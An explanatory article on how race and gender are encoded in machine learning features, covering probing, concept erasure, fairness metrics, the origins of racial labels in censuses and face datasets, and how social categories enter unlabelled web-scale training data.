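# How gender and race categories appear in the features that machine learning models learn

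## Learned features, social categories and how the two are compared

Machine learning models turn inputs such as images, sentences or medical records into lists of numbers, and training determines which properties those numbers represent. Many of these properties correlate with gender and race, even when developers never supplied either as a label. Researchers have measured these correlations in word vectors, image models, language models and medical imaging systems. The literature has often conflated such measurements with the separate question of what the correlations mean for the people in those categories.

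CheXzero is a model that detects disease in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on X-rays from a Boston hospital paired with radiologists' reports, without labels for disease, race or sex. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) froze the model's weights and trained a simple classifier on the outputs of its second-to-last layer to identify patients recorded as Black. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient from the other groups. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, looked at the same 480 X-rays and did barely better than guessing.

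The written reports seem unlikely to be the source of this information. Radiology reports generally leave out demographics, as Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, and models trained on images alone give much the same result. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) predicted self-reported race with a score of 0.76 from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, and 0.78 from RAD-DINO, a version trained further on medical scans.

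### Features, directions and kinds of training

A feature is a property of the input that a model computes internally and can use for its output. In an image model, early layers compute features such as edges and blobs of colour, and later layers compute features closer to the task. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is called a representation, or embedding. RAD-DINO's has 768 entries, so each X-ray is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction is a line in that space along which one property increases. It can capture a property that is spread over hundreds of entries. How far a representation x lies along a direction w is the sum of the products of their matching entries: w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … .

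Models can learn features through supervised, unsupervised or self-supervised training. In supervised training, each example comes with the right answer, such as "pneumonia" or "cat", and the model adjusts until its outputs match. Unsupervised training supplies no answers and looks for structure in the data, such as clusters of similar items. Self-supervised training is a form of unsupervised training that derives answers from the data itself. RAD-DINO learned this way from about 838,000 images, by filling in hidden parts of a scan and giving matching representations to different views of the same scan. CheXzero learned by matching each X-ray with its own report.

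Supervised models can also be trained without race labels, using labels for something else. Roberts (2018), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Popular Pre-Trained Convolutional Neural Networks Implicitly Learn*, took three networks trained to recognise everyday objects and found that race, gender and age could be predicted from their features for face photographs, even with very few labelled examples. Such networks are often reused as starting points for other tasks, a practice called transfer learning, so the information in their features can carry over to those tasks. Whether race can be predicted from a model's features does not seem to depend on the kind of training. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, distinguished Black from White patients in six models, which included supervised, self-supervised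 and image-text models, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.90.

### The linear probe

The crudest comparison takes one entry of the representation and asks whether it correlates with group membership, that is, whether it runs higher on average in one group. A category spread thinly over many entries would escape this test. The standard tool is therefore the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced and compared to a thermometer placed inside the network. It is a simple classifier with the score

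score(x) = w·x + b

and the researcher chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the score separates the groups as well as possible on one set of people, then tests it on others. The model itself stays untouched. Race labels come in only here, from the researcher.

A probe's result needs a baseline. Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, probed a chess network for whether White was ahead in material and got 77 per cent accuracy, but White was ahead on 76 per cent of the boards, so always guessing "ahead" would have done almost as well. AUROC does not depend on how common each group is, but it needs a baseline too. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, probed for race in an untrained network with random weights and obtained AUROCs of 0.70 for White, 0.75 for Asian and 0.67 for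 Black patients. A network trained only on everyday photographs gave 0.77, 0.79 and 0.78, practically the same as one trained on X-rays. The images therefore contain information about race that even arbitrary processing partly preserves, and the probe itself does some of the work of combining it, so a good probe score does not by itself show that the model has learned race.

A probe also finds only properties that the researcher has defined beforehand, as Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*. If the researcher defines four racial groups, the probe will sort people into four. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) describes a probe that sorts faces into 126 combinations of race, age and gender.

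### The mean-difference direction

A cheaper way to find a direction needs no fitting at all. Average the representations in each group and subtract:

d = mean(x | group 1) − mean(x | group 0)

Suppose each representation has just two entries. Group 1 consists of the points (7, 1) and (1, 7), and group 0 consists of (3, 1) and (1, 3). The group means are (4, 4) and (2, 2), so their difference is d = (2, 2). Neither entry alone separates the groups, but the sum of the entries does, since it is 8 for every point in group 1 and 4 for every point in group 0. Moving a point along d increases this sum.

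Once there is a direction, one can take it out. Projecting out d means subtracting from each point the part of it that lies along d:

x′ = x − ((x·d) / (d·d)) d

For (7, 1) the fraction is 16/8 = 2, so the point becomes (7, 1) − (4, 4) = (3, −3). Likewise, (1, 7) becomes (−3, 3), and the points of group 0 become (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups now have the mean (0, 0). This is the simplest kind of concept erasure, which means altering a representation so that a given class of classifiers can no longer predict a category from it. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) applied it to gender in word vectors and found that one projection was enough to stop linear classifiers from separating the groups. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) give the mathematical reason in *LEACE*. A linear probe fitted with any of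 the usual (convex) measures of error can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all the groups have the same mean.

The groups can still differ when their means are equal. In the example, the points of group 1 still lie three times as far from the centre as those of group 0, so a rule based on distance sorts all four correctly. A simple cut-off can also treat the groups differently. "Positive if the first entry exceeds 2" selects one of the two members of group 1 and nobody from group 0. The projection ensures only that every linear score has the same average in both groups, so the word "erasure" considerably overstates its effect. On the real word vectors, Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a non-linear classifier still recovered gender with 81.6 per cent accuracy. They also warn that a few outliers can pull a group's mean away from most of its members, which shifts d as well.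 More elaborate methods address some of these problems.

### Encoding, reliance and unequal treatment

Three claims about a model and a social category are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

A representation encodes a category if a classifier, called a probe, can predict the category from it. Encoding is established when a probe beats sensible baselines on people outside its training data. If a linear probe fails, the category may still be encoded, because a non-linear probe might succeed.

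A model relies on information about a category if changing that information changes the model's output. A probe cannot show this, because the researcher fits it afterwards and the test does not involve the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore treats probe results as correlational. Belinkov reports an experiment by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues in which probes could detect a property that was of no use for the task the model had learned. Evidence of reliance has to come from intervention, in which researchers remove the information from the representation, or add to it, and check whether the output changes. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from a language model in this way, the properties that probes detected most easily were not always those whose removal changed its output. Interventions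 on race are also hard to interpret, because removing information about race removes information about other things that correlate with it, and a change in the output may be due to them.

Unequal treatment means that members of one group get worse decisions or worse outcomes, so the evidence for it has to come from counting decisions and outcomes by group. It can occur even when the model doesn't rely on the category, for instance if a disease looks different in one group's images and the model handles that difference badly.

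Kim and colleagues measured a version of all three on 230,697 chest X-rays. Race was strongly encoded, with an average AUROC of 0.83, but removing its linear trace and refitting the disease classifier lowered the AUROC for detecting disease by only 0.0015. Heart failure was less strongly encoded, at 0.774, but removing its trace lowered the AUROC by 0.018, twelve times as much. Among four racial groups, the gap between the highest and lowest AUROC averaged 0.069.

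These figures have limitations. A non-linear classifier could still recover race at 0.91 after the removal. A refitted classifier can also change its output for individual patients without losing overall accuracy, so the test is weaker than a direct test of reliance. A best-minus-worst gap can never be negative, so chance variation in small groups inflates it. A gap on stored images also doesn't show that any patient received worse care. Even so, no one could have predicted the second and third figures from the first.

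### Measures of fairness

Most models output a score, and someone picks a threshold above which a case counts as positive. A shared threshold is one cut-off for everybody. Take two groups of 100 patients with invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 40 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Healthy and flagged | 6 | 8 |
| Rate of positive decisions | 36% | 20% |
| False-negative rate | 25% | 40% |
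| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, is a fairness standard that requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups. The model fails it here because it flags 36 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. A model that made no errors would also fail, since it would flag 40 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. Whether this failure counts against the model or the standard depends on why the illness rates differ and whether the diagnoses can be trusted.

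Another standard compares error rates between groups. The false-negative rate is the share of ill people whom the model misses, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy people whom it flags. A model satisfies equalised odds, or equal odds, if both rates are the same across groups, and a form of equal opportunity if just one is. In the table the false-positive rates match, but the model misses 40 per cent of ill people in group B and 25 per cent in group A. Missing ill people is the error that matters most for a screening tool, and Yang and colleagues call the difference in this rate between groups the underdiagnosis disparity. When the model's output is "no finding", a false positive is instead a sick patient whom the model calls healthy.

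AUROC within each group measures how well the model ranks ill people above healthy people of the same group, independently of any threshold. Similar AUROCs can hide large differences in error rates at a shared threshold. Suppose the ill patients in group A score 9 and 7 and the healthy ones 5 and 3, while everyone in group B scores three points lower, with 6 and 4 for the ill and 2 and 0 for the healthy. Both groups have a perfect AUROC of 1, but with a shared threshold of 5.5 the model catches every ill patient in group A and misses half of those in group B. Real models show a milder form of this. Kim and colleagues found AUROC gaps of 0.05 to 0.07 by age and race, but gaps of 0.14 to 0.17 in false-positive rates once they fixed a threshold.

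An AUROC for the whole population mixes pairs from the same group with pairs from different groups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to split it into these parts. In the example, a healthy patient from group A ranks above an ill patient from group B in one pairing out of four, which can't be seen from either group's own AUROC.

### Race and gender as social categories

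All these measures take the groups as given. Calling race and gender social categories means that history and institutions created the groupings and set the terms of belonging to them, and that these groupings still have real effects on people's work, housing, health and treatment by others. Kim and colleagues, for example, used the race entered most often across a patient's hospital admissions and merged the entries into White, Black, Asian and Other, so "race" in their results is a summary of administrative records. The direction d is a difference between averages in one set of people and may differ in another set. It is therefore not an essence, meaning a property that all members of a group share, that nobody else has, and that makes them members. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that, in heart ultrasound, predictions of race were less accurate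 than those of age and sex, carried over poorly between institutions, and seemed to depend on known confounders, meaning other characteristics that differ in frequency between racial groups. Prediction from X-rays is more robust, and Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, could find no single image property that explains it, but an unexplained correlation does not define race. If a patient reports that she is Black and a probe scores her as White, the probe is wrong.

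## How racial and gender categories are drawn up and used as labels

A probe for race learns to reproduce one column of a dataset, so the meaning of its score depends on who filled in that column and which options they had. In the United States, most of the options go back to the census. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) traces them from 1790, when the form separated free white people from "all other free persons" and slaves. The 1890 census had a category for people with "one-fourth black blood". In 1930 the census dropped the last mixed category and counted anyone with any African ancestry as "Negro".

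Interviewers for the US census decided which racial category a person belonged to until 1960, when the census began asking people to classify themselves, as Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) recount in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*. In 1977, a federal directive set out five groups for government statistics, which many companies and schools also adopted. Its 1997 revision made Hispanic an ethnicity instead of a race and let people choose more than one race. A person's recorded race could therefore change between censuses even if nothing about them had changed.

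Machine learning takes race and gender labels from whatever records exist. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The reporters took their race labels from the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, which sorted defendants into five groups plus "Other". Jeff Larson, one of the reporters, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the office had classified people. Police forces may ask people their race, copy it from a state record or rely on an officer's impression, and a person's race can differ between records in the same jurisdiction.

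Hanna and colleagues adapt a table by the sociologist Wendy Roth, which separates several things that a column called "race" may contain. In shortened form:

| What the column contains | Who supplies it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | The person, choosing from a fixed list | Population change, disease rates |
| Observed race | Somebody else, from appearance or after talking to the person | Discrimination, policing, housing segregation |
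| Reflected race | The person, saying what others take them to be | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | An observer or an instrument, recording skin colour, hair or facial features | Discrimination based on appearance |

"The feature tracks race" means something different for each row. It also matters whether the label came from the same image that the model receives. Annotators usually assign race to face photographs by looking at them, so the information must be visible to people, and it is unsurprising that a probe can predict the labels. In the chest X-ray studies, nobody assigned the race labels by looking at the X-rays, so the probe's success was a new finding that the images contain information about race.

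### Labels in face datasets

For *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (2020), Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues read the documentation of 92 image databases that appeared in research on face analysis. In 33 of them every image had a gender label, and 15 of these also had race labels. Only six of the 15 came with any explanation of how their makers had arrived at the race labels, and only four of the 33 came with one for the gender labels.

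Racial categories varied widely between databases. One used "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", while another used White, Asian, Black and Indian. Gender was almost always male or female, though the PubFig database had labels for "male" and "attractive woman" but none for other women. PubFig's makers kept a label only if three paid annotators agreed on it. This excluded faces the annotators disagreed about, so a model's accuracy on the remaining faces overstates how neatly faces fit the categories.

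The same racial category may be applied differently in different datasets. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, took four face datasets (FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW) that all had the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, and trained the same kind of image network on each to reproduce its annotators' labels. The networks matched 81 to 93 per cent of the labels on unseen photographs from their own dataset, but averaged between 72 and 81 per cent on the other three. The network trained on BFW matched only 64 per cent of FairFace's labels.

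Networks trained on different datasets might disagree because the annotators followed different rules, or because the networks were tested on kinds of faces missing from their training data. BFW, for instance, contains only 800 people. Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds, trained a network on each third, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Networks trained on thirds of one dataset mostly agreed more than networks trained on the four whole datasets did. On LAOFIW's faces, the averages were 0.78 and 0.71. Networks trained on thirds of LAOFIW were the exception and agreed less. Khan and Fu conclude that the annotators' rules conflict. That seems likely, but thirds of one dataset also share a source of photographs, and networks trained on similar photographs may classify unfamiliar ones similarly.

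Agreement across the four datasets was highest for faces labelled Black, at 0.78, followed by East Asian at 0.73, South Asian at 0.645 and White at 0.615. Some people got conflicting labels in picture after picture while others got the same label nearly every time, so the disagreements were not randomly spread over poor photographs.

Khan and Fu suspected that the datasets contained a narrower selection of Black and East Asian faces. They collected photographs of eight ethnic groups and had the four networks classify them. Agreement was 0.96 for Koreans, 0.94 for Icelanders and 0.89 for Gambians, but 0.58 for Ethiopians, 0.49 for Sardinians, 0.47 for Filipinos and 0.35 for the Baloch. These figures are rough because each group had only 27 to 49 hand-picked photographs, but the differences are large. One possible reason for the gap between Gambians and Ethiopians is that the datasets may lean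 towards American photographs, and most Black Americans descend from West and Central Africans. A direction fitted to such labels may then follow a typical West African appearance more closely than it follows being Black.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru avoided racial labels in *Gender Shades* (2018), their audit of commercial programs that classified faces by gender. They labelled photographs of members of parliament by skin type, using a dermatologists' scale, and a dermatologist made the final decisions. Their reasons, as quoted by Scheuerman and colleagues, were that racial labels are unstable and that default camera settings suit lighter skin. The programs they audited misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

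Skin type was a good choice here because it may be closely related to the cause of a camera's errors. It would be a poorer choice for testing a program that decides on loans from financial records. Skin type is also not the same as race, since people of one race vary in skin colour and others treat them differently because of it. Buolamwini and Gebru used male and female as their gender categories because the programs they tested output only those labels. They assigned these categories based on names, titles and appearance.

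### Race as a status that segregation maintains

Benthall and Haynes think that better labelling would not address the main problem. They describe race as an ascribed status, a position in a hierarchy that other people and institutions assign to someone. Appearance, ancestry and class all influence the assignment, but none of them determines it. In 1922 the US Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was Japanese, because he was not Caucasian. The next year it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, who was Indian, ruling that he was Caucasian but not white.

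Segregation keeps this hierarchy going. Landlords, schools and employers sort people by racial category into different districts, classrooms and jobs, which is also how postcodes come to correlate with race. The separated groups then have different opportunities and outcomes, and those differences make the categories seem well founded to the next generation. Benthall and Haynes admit that this cycle simplifies the sociology they draw on.

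Model designers face a dilemma over race. If they ignore it, the model learns from data that reflect unequal outcomes and carries those outcomes forward. COMPAS did not take race as an input, yet its errors differed by race. To correct for race, designers have to give everyone a racial label and treat it as a fact about them. This reifies race, meaning it treats a social arrangement as a thing in its own right. Benthall and Haynes believe this happens even when the purpose is anti-racist, and they point out that civil rights law adopted categories that earlier law had created for subjugation.

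The two sides of the dilemma do not have equal support. Researchers can count the errors of a model that ignores race. Benthall and Haynes use history and theory to argue that a fairness correction inside a model could strengthen racial categories in society, but they do not measure whether it does.

### Finding segregated groups without racial labels

Their proposed way out is to detect segregation directly, with unsupervised learning, and to apply fairness corrections to the groups that this reveals. The usual measure of segregation cannot do the job because it requires racial labels from the start. It is the index of dissimilarity,

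D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

where wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in district i, and W and B are the totals for the whole town. D is 0 if both groups are spread over the districts in the same way and 1 if they share no district.

The alternative is to start from traits that influence how people assign race. An invented town, for example, has four districts with 100 residents each. In the two northern districts, 80 per cent of residents have darker skin, 70 per cent have a low income and 30 per cent have a grandparent born abroad. In the two southern districts, the figures are 20, 30 and 30 per cent.

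The averages for the town are 50, 50 and 30, so the northern districts differ from them by (+30, +20, 0) and the southern ones by (−30, −20, 0). The first principal component, the direction along which the districts differ most, is proportional to (3, 2, 0). Each resident therefore scores 3 points for darker skin and 2 for a low income. The grandparent adds no points because that trait does not differ between districts. A cut-off of 2.5 puts everyone with darker skin into one group and everyone else into the other, and D for these groups is 0.6. A bank could now require its lending model to satisfy equal opportunity between the two groups without asking for anybody's race.

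Small changes in the percentages can change the result. If 70 per cent of people in the north had darker skin and 80 per cent had a low income, compared with 30 and 20 per cent in the south, the direction would be (2, 3, 0). The same cut-off would then separate poor residents from the rest, and the bank would be correcting for class. Benthall and Haynes foresee that the groups may not match recognised races and suggest comparing them with recorded race to check. They would welcome some mismatches, because these could reveal a form of segregation that no official category covers.

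One proposed method for social networks adds up the traits of each pair of connected people and takes the principal component of these sums. This method can fail even with perfect data. Suppose everyone has the same number of friends. Half of the people have trait P, which doesn't affect who befriends whom, and a tenth have trait Q and befriend only others who have it. The sum for P can be 0, 1 or 2, with a variance of 0.5, and the sum for Q is either 0 or 2, with a variance of 0.36. The principal component follows the larger variance, so it picks out P, although only Q separates people in the network.

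Another formula that Benthall and Haynes discuss would expose the mistake. The assortativity coefficient is

r = (Σeᵢᵢ − Σaᵢbᵢ) / (1 − Σaᵢbᵢ)

where eᵢᵢ is the share of ties that stay within group i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of ties that begin and end in it. It compares the ties within groups with the number that chance would produce, and it gives 0 for P and 1 for Q. Searching for the groups with the highest r might therefore work better than the principal component. Benthall and Haynes describe both versions as sketches that they had not implemented or tested.

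### Whether inferred groups can replace race

Hanna and colleagues agree with much of this diagnosis but doubt the remedy, mainly because people do sort one another by race, and replacing race with something that resembles it leaves that problem unaddressed. In the version of the town where income dominates, a well-off Black resident lands in the same group as well-off white residents. If the bank's model treats him worse than them, a comparison of the two groups may miss it. Keeping recorded race as a check would answer the objection, and Benthall and Haynes need it anyway to validate their groups, but the method would then still rely on racial labels.

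They also object that race works differently in different institutions, so a measure built on housing may be of little use for courts or employers. Using schools or workplaces instead of districts in the same calculation could partly answer this objection. The measure would still fit police stops badly, because officers act on what they see, regardless of who a person's neighbours and colleagues are.

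People may also interpret race-like groups as races, as customers of genetic ancestry tests do with their results despite geneticists' warnings. Nothing in the proposal prevents this, and using skin tone from photographs as an input makes it more likely.

Finally, they ask who classifies people, for what purpose, and whether the system should exist at all. These questions apply equally to recorded race and inferred groups, so they give no reason to prefer either. For researchers who do go ahead, Hanna and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of race label that fits the outcome, explaining the choice, and collecting more than one kind where possible.

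### Traits, separate formulas and changing identities

Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want researchers to stop using racial categories in machine learning. They argue that the usual categories are American, fit Europe badly and erase people of mixed race. They would instead record the traits that lead to discrimination in a given setting, such as skin tone, facial features, language or nationality, and choose these traits together with the people affected.

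Labelling specific traits instead of race would suit a speech recogniser that fails on certain accents, because accent explains the failure better than race does. It works less well where people discriminate by category. A landlord who turns away applicants he takes to be Black may be responding to a name, a voice and a photograph together. An analyst who combines those traits to find the applicants he rejected has recreated something close to observed race.

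Research papers often introduce "a protected attribute A (e.g. race or gender)" and apply the same formula to either. In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang (2025) argues that substituting one identity for another needs a justification each time. One of her examples is a stereotype benchmark whose makers repeated each sentence with every group. It therefore includes the statement that Asians should not be in science and engineering, which is nearly the opposite of the actual stereotype.

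By Wang's figures, dividing Americans into Black and White leaves out 11 per cent of them, while dividing them into men and women leaves out 1 to 2 per cent. Counting a multiracial person in two racial groups can be informative, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman contradicts the meaning of "non-binary". American courts also examine a government's use of race more strictly than its use of gender, so a correction that is lawful for gender may be unlawful for race.

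Wang's point also applies to the segregation method. American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender. If every district is about half female, gender contributes nothing to the principal component, and the method would not identify women as a group to protect, however badly they fare at work. Wang does not claim that every measure must be specific to one category. Comparing wages, for example, makes sense for race, gender and disability.

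Lu, Kay and McKee (2022), in *Subverting machines, fluctuating identities*, question whether a fixed label can represent identity at all. Datasets record identity as discrete, unchanging and innate, but they argue that it varies by degree and by situation, and that it forms through interaction between people. They imagine an employee who gives his orientation as heterosexual in a workplace survey but looks only for men on a dating app. A fairness check based on the survey would count him in the wrong group. A finer scale would not solve this, because there is no number for how much of a woman someone is. People can also revise their categories as they interact, while a trained model keeps applying the old ones.

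How often this matters in practice is less certain. Benthall and Haynes cite work by Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner, who found that Americans' recorded race sometimes changed after events such as imprisonment or going on welfare. Critics have attributed those changes to measurement error. Both explanations are reasons to collect labels again from time to time, but they don't show that most labels are wrong.

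### The case for coarse categories

Nobody can count errors by group without some label. Reporters could see the difference in COMPAS's false-positive rates only because they had the sheriff's categories, even though the origin of those categories was unknown. This is why Hanna and colleagues, despite their criticism, want to keep race as a measure.

Imperfect labels can still reveal a disparity. Suppose a program wrongly flags 40 per cent of the innocent people in one group and 20 per cent in another group of the same size, and a clerk has swapped one group label in ten at random. The recorded rates become 38 and 22 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. Random labelling mistakes tend to make a disparity look smaller than it is, and they seldom produce one where none exists.

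Khan and Fu's results suggest, however, that real labeling mistakes are not random. If annotators regularly leave Ethiopians out of the category Black, an audit may show that a program works well for Black people even though it fails for Ethiopians, and correcting random errors would not fix this. Audits that use coarse categories are therefore more reliable when they find a disparity than when they find none. Benthall and Haynes recommend recording who assigned each racial label, when, and in what circumstances. An auditor could then at least distinguish a patient's own answer from a clerk's guess.

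## How social categories enter data that carries no labels

Most of the data that large models learn from has no labels for race or gender. C4, a collection of 365 million web pages that Google assembled to train language models, is plain text. LAION-400M consists of about 400 million images with captions taken from web pages. Both still contain much information about social categories, which comes from the words people use about one another, institutions that sort people, the decisions of those who assemble the data, and the output of earlier models.

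### Words that name and describe people

Writers name groups, use gendered pronouns and choose some words more often for one group than for another. A model that learns to predict text learns from those choices. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned particular ethnicities. Of these words, 73.2 per cent were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7 per cent near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles, at 4.5 points, and absent in Al Jazeera articles. A question-answering model trained on C4 also favoured Jewish people over Arab people, for example when asked whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. Dodge and colleagues note that they have not shown that the wording caused the model's answers.

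Captions also bring social categories into image data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to label nearly 200 million people in the dataset's images by apparent gender and race, then identified captions containing any of 63 crime-related words. Men appeared with these captions 57 per cent more often than their share of the dataset would predict. The excess was 51 per cent for people labelled Black and 206 per cent for those labelled Middle Eastern, while White and East Asian people appeared 22 per cent less often than expected.

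The race labels are rough. The classifier returned "unclear" for more than half of the people, and two human annotators agreed with each other only moderately. Girrbach and colleagues also trained the classifier on pictures whose captions contained country names and related terms, so it may have partly learned what news photographs from a region look like, which would inflate the Middle Eastern figure.

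Their gender results are firmer. For some 2,300 social roles, such as "sailor" and "client", they calculated how often the word accompanied pictures of women rather than men in the dataset. They then measured how strongly CLIP, a model that matches images with text, associated the same word with each gender. A linear fit on the dataset figures explained 57 to 71 per cent of the variation between words in CLIP, and about 64 per cent in the image generator Stable Diffusion. Only 17 per cent of the images of people show both men and women, so the words in a caption usually appear with only one gender. The same analysis for race was inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

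### Places, schools, jobs and names

Data can also reveal a social category that it doesn't label. Given the segregation that Benthall and Haynes describe, where someone lives or works also gives information about their race, and often their gender. Dodge and colleagues used a dialect classifier that depends on this. Its makers combined census figures on race with 60 million tweets whose locations were known. Nobody recorded the race of the people tweeting, so the method works only because Americans of different races tend to live in different places.

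*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Suchin Gururangan and colleagues of the quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3's training text. The filter was more likely to rate writing as high quality if it came from larger, wealthier and urban schools. This finding concerns wealth and location, but both are related to race in the United States.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) matched people named in samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to entries in the database Wikidata. An average sample contained about 100,500 mentions of men and 27,500 of women. Politicians, actors and writers were among the most common occupations, so the gap partly reflects who has held the jobs that attract coverage. It also partly reflects Wikidata, which has more entries for men.

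Such traces matter most when the data omits the category itself. US creditors must treat applicants fairly without collecting their race or sex, as Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, and analysts checking for bias often use location or behaviour as a proxy.

### How weak proxies add up

A single proxy is usually a poor guide to anyone's group. If a feature has correlation r with membership of a group, the difference between the average inside the group and the average outside it is

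gap = |r|σ / √(p(1 − p))

where σ is the feature's standard deviation over everyone and p is the group's share of the population. Take two groups of equal size and a correlation of 0.3. The gap is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 standard deviations. If the feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, guessing membership from it gives an AUROC of about 0.67.

Adding up twenty such features makes the gap between the groups twenty times as large. If the features are independent within each group, the spread within each group grows only by a factor of √20, or about 4.47, because chance deviations partly cancel. Each feature separates the groups by 0.63 within-group standard deviations, since the spread within a group is slightly smaller than the spread over everyone. The sum therefore separates them by 0.63 × 4.47 = 2.8 within-group standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.98.

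| Number of features | AUROC if independent within groups | AUROC if correlated at 0.3 within groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

This is why deleting the race or gender column from a dataset does not remove that information. However, the last column of the table shows why 0.98 should not be taken as typical. Postcode, school and income are correlated even among people of the same race, so each additional feature adds less information. If that correlation is 0.3, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.79, however many features are used.

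The sum also works only if every feature points the right way. A researcher with race labels can align the features by fitting a probe, but an unsupervised method might not align them.

### A map that recovers withheld attributes

Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, tested this with a self-organising map, an old unsupervised method. The map is a square grid of units, and each unit stores a list of numbers as long as one person's record. Training takes one record x at a time, finds the unit whose list w is closest to it, and moves that unit and its neighbours towards the record:

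w ← w + αh(x − w)

Here α sets the step size, and h gets smaller with distance on the grid, so neighbouring units come to resemble each other. After training, each person has three coordinates: the row and column of the closest unit, and the distance between the person's record and that unit's list.

One dataset contained answers from five countries to 22 World Values Survey questions on ethics and morals, with age withheld. The other was a US census survey, from which Bingham and colleagues withheld age, income and capital gains. They also deleted every census column that correlated above 0.3 with the withheld attribute. The remaining columns were weak proxies, and the strongest had a correlation of 0.27 with age.

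The third coordinate alone put Canadian respondents roughly in order of age, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The correlations for the other four countries ranged from 0.52 to 0.73. In the census data, they were 0.83 for age, 0.69 for income and 0.43 for capital gains. Five other unsupervised methods, including principal components, reached at most 0.44 on any of these tasks, even when Bingham and colleagues searched for the best linear combination of all of each method's coordinates.

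The formula for the gap between groups also comes from this study, which proves it is exact for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The highest such correlation in the results was 0.80, which would put the group averages 1.6 standard deviations apart for an attribute that split people into two equal groups.

The study withheld age and income measures, so it supports the mechanism but does not test it for race or gender. Bingham and colleagues say that unordered categories such as race and gender would need different metrics. The results also depended heavily on the method. On the same Canadian answers, the map scored 0.85 and principal components scored 0.44, so an auditor who had tried only principal components would have underestimated how much the answers reveal about age.

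### Deciding what to collect

People who collect images from the web find them by searching for words. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of computer vision, was built by searching the web for nouns on a list and having human workers check the results. Its most widely used version includes "groom" and "miniskirt", and searches for those words return people already sorted by gender and dress. Researchers in self-supervised learning often train on ImageNet without using its labels, but this does not undo the selection. Ryan Steed and Aylin Caliskan have found human-like biases in models trained this way.

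CLIP's training data has a similar origin: OpenAI gathered its 400 million image-text pairs with 500,000 web queries, according to Hong and colleagues. *PASS* (2021) offers a dataset without people to replace ImageNet in self-supervised training. Leaving people out removes the most direct way for social categories to enter the data, though pictures of homes, clothes and streets can still carry information about the people who live there or wear them.

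### Filtering text

C4 began as a snapshot of Common Crawl from April 2019. Its makers deleted every page that contained any word from a list of obscene and offensive terms, originally compiled to keep those terms out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues found that this filter removed 42 per cent of the pages that the dialect classifier assigned to African American English and 32 per cent of those it assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those it assigned to White-aligned English. The filter was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample of the deleted pages, only 31 per cent belonged to clusters of mainly sexual content. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

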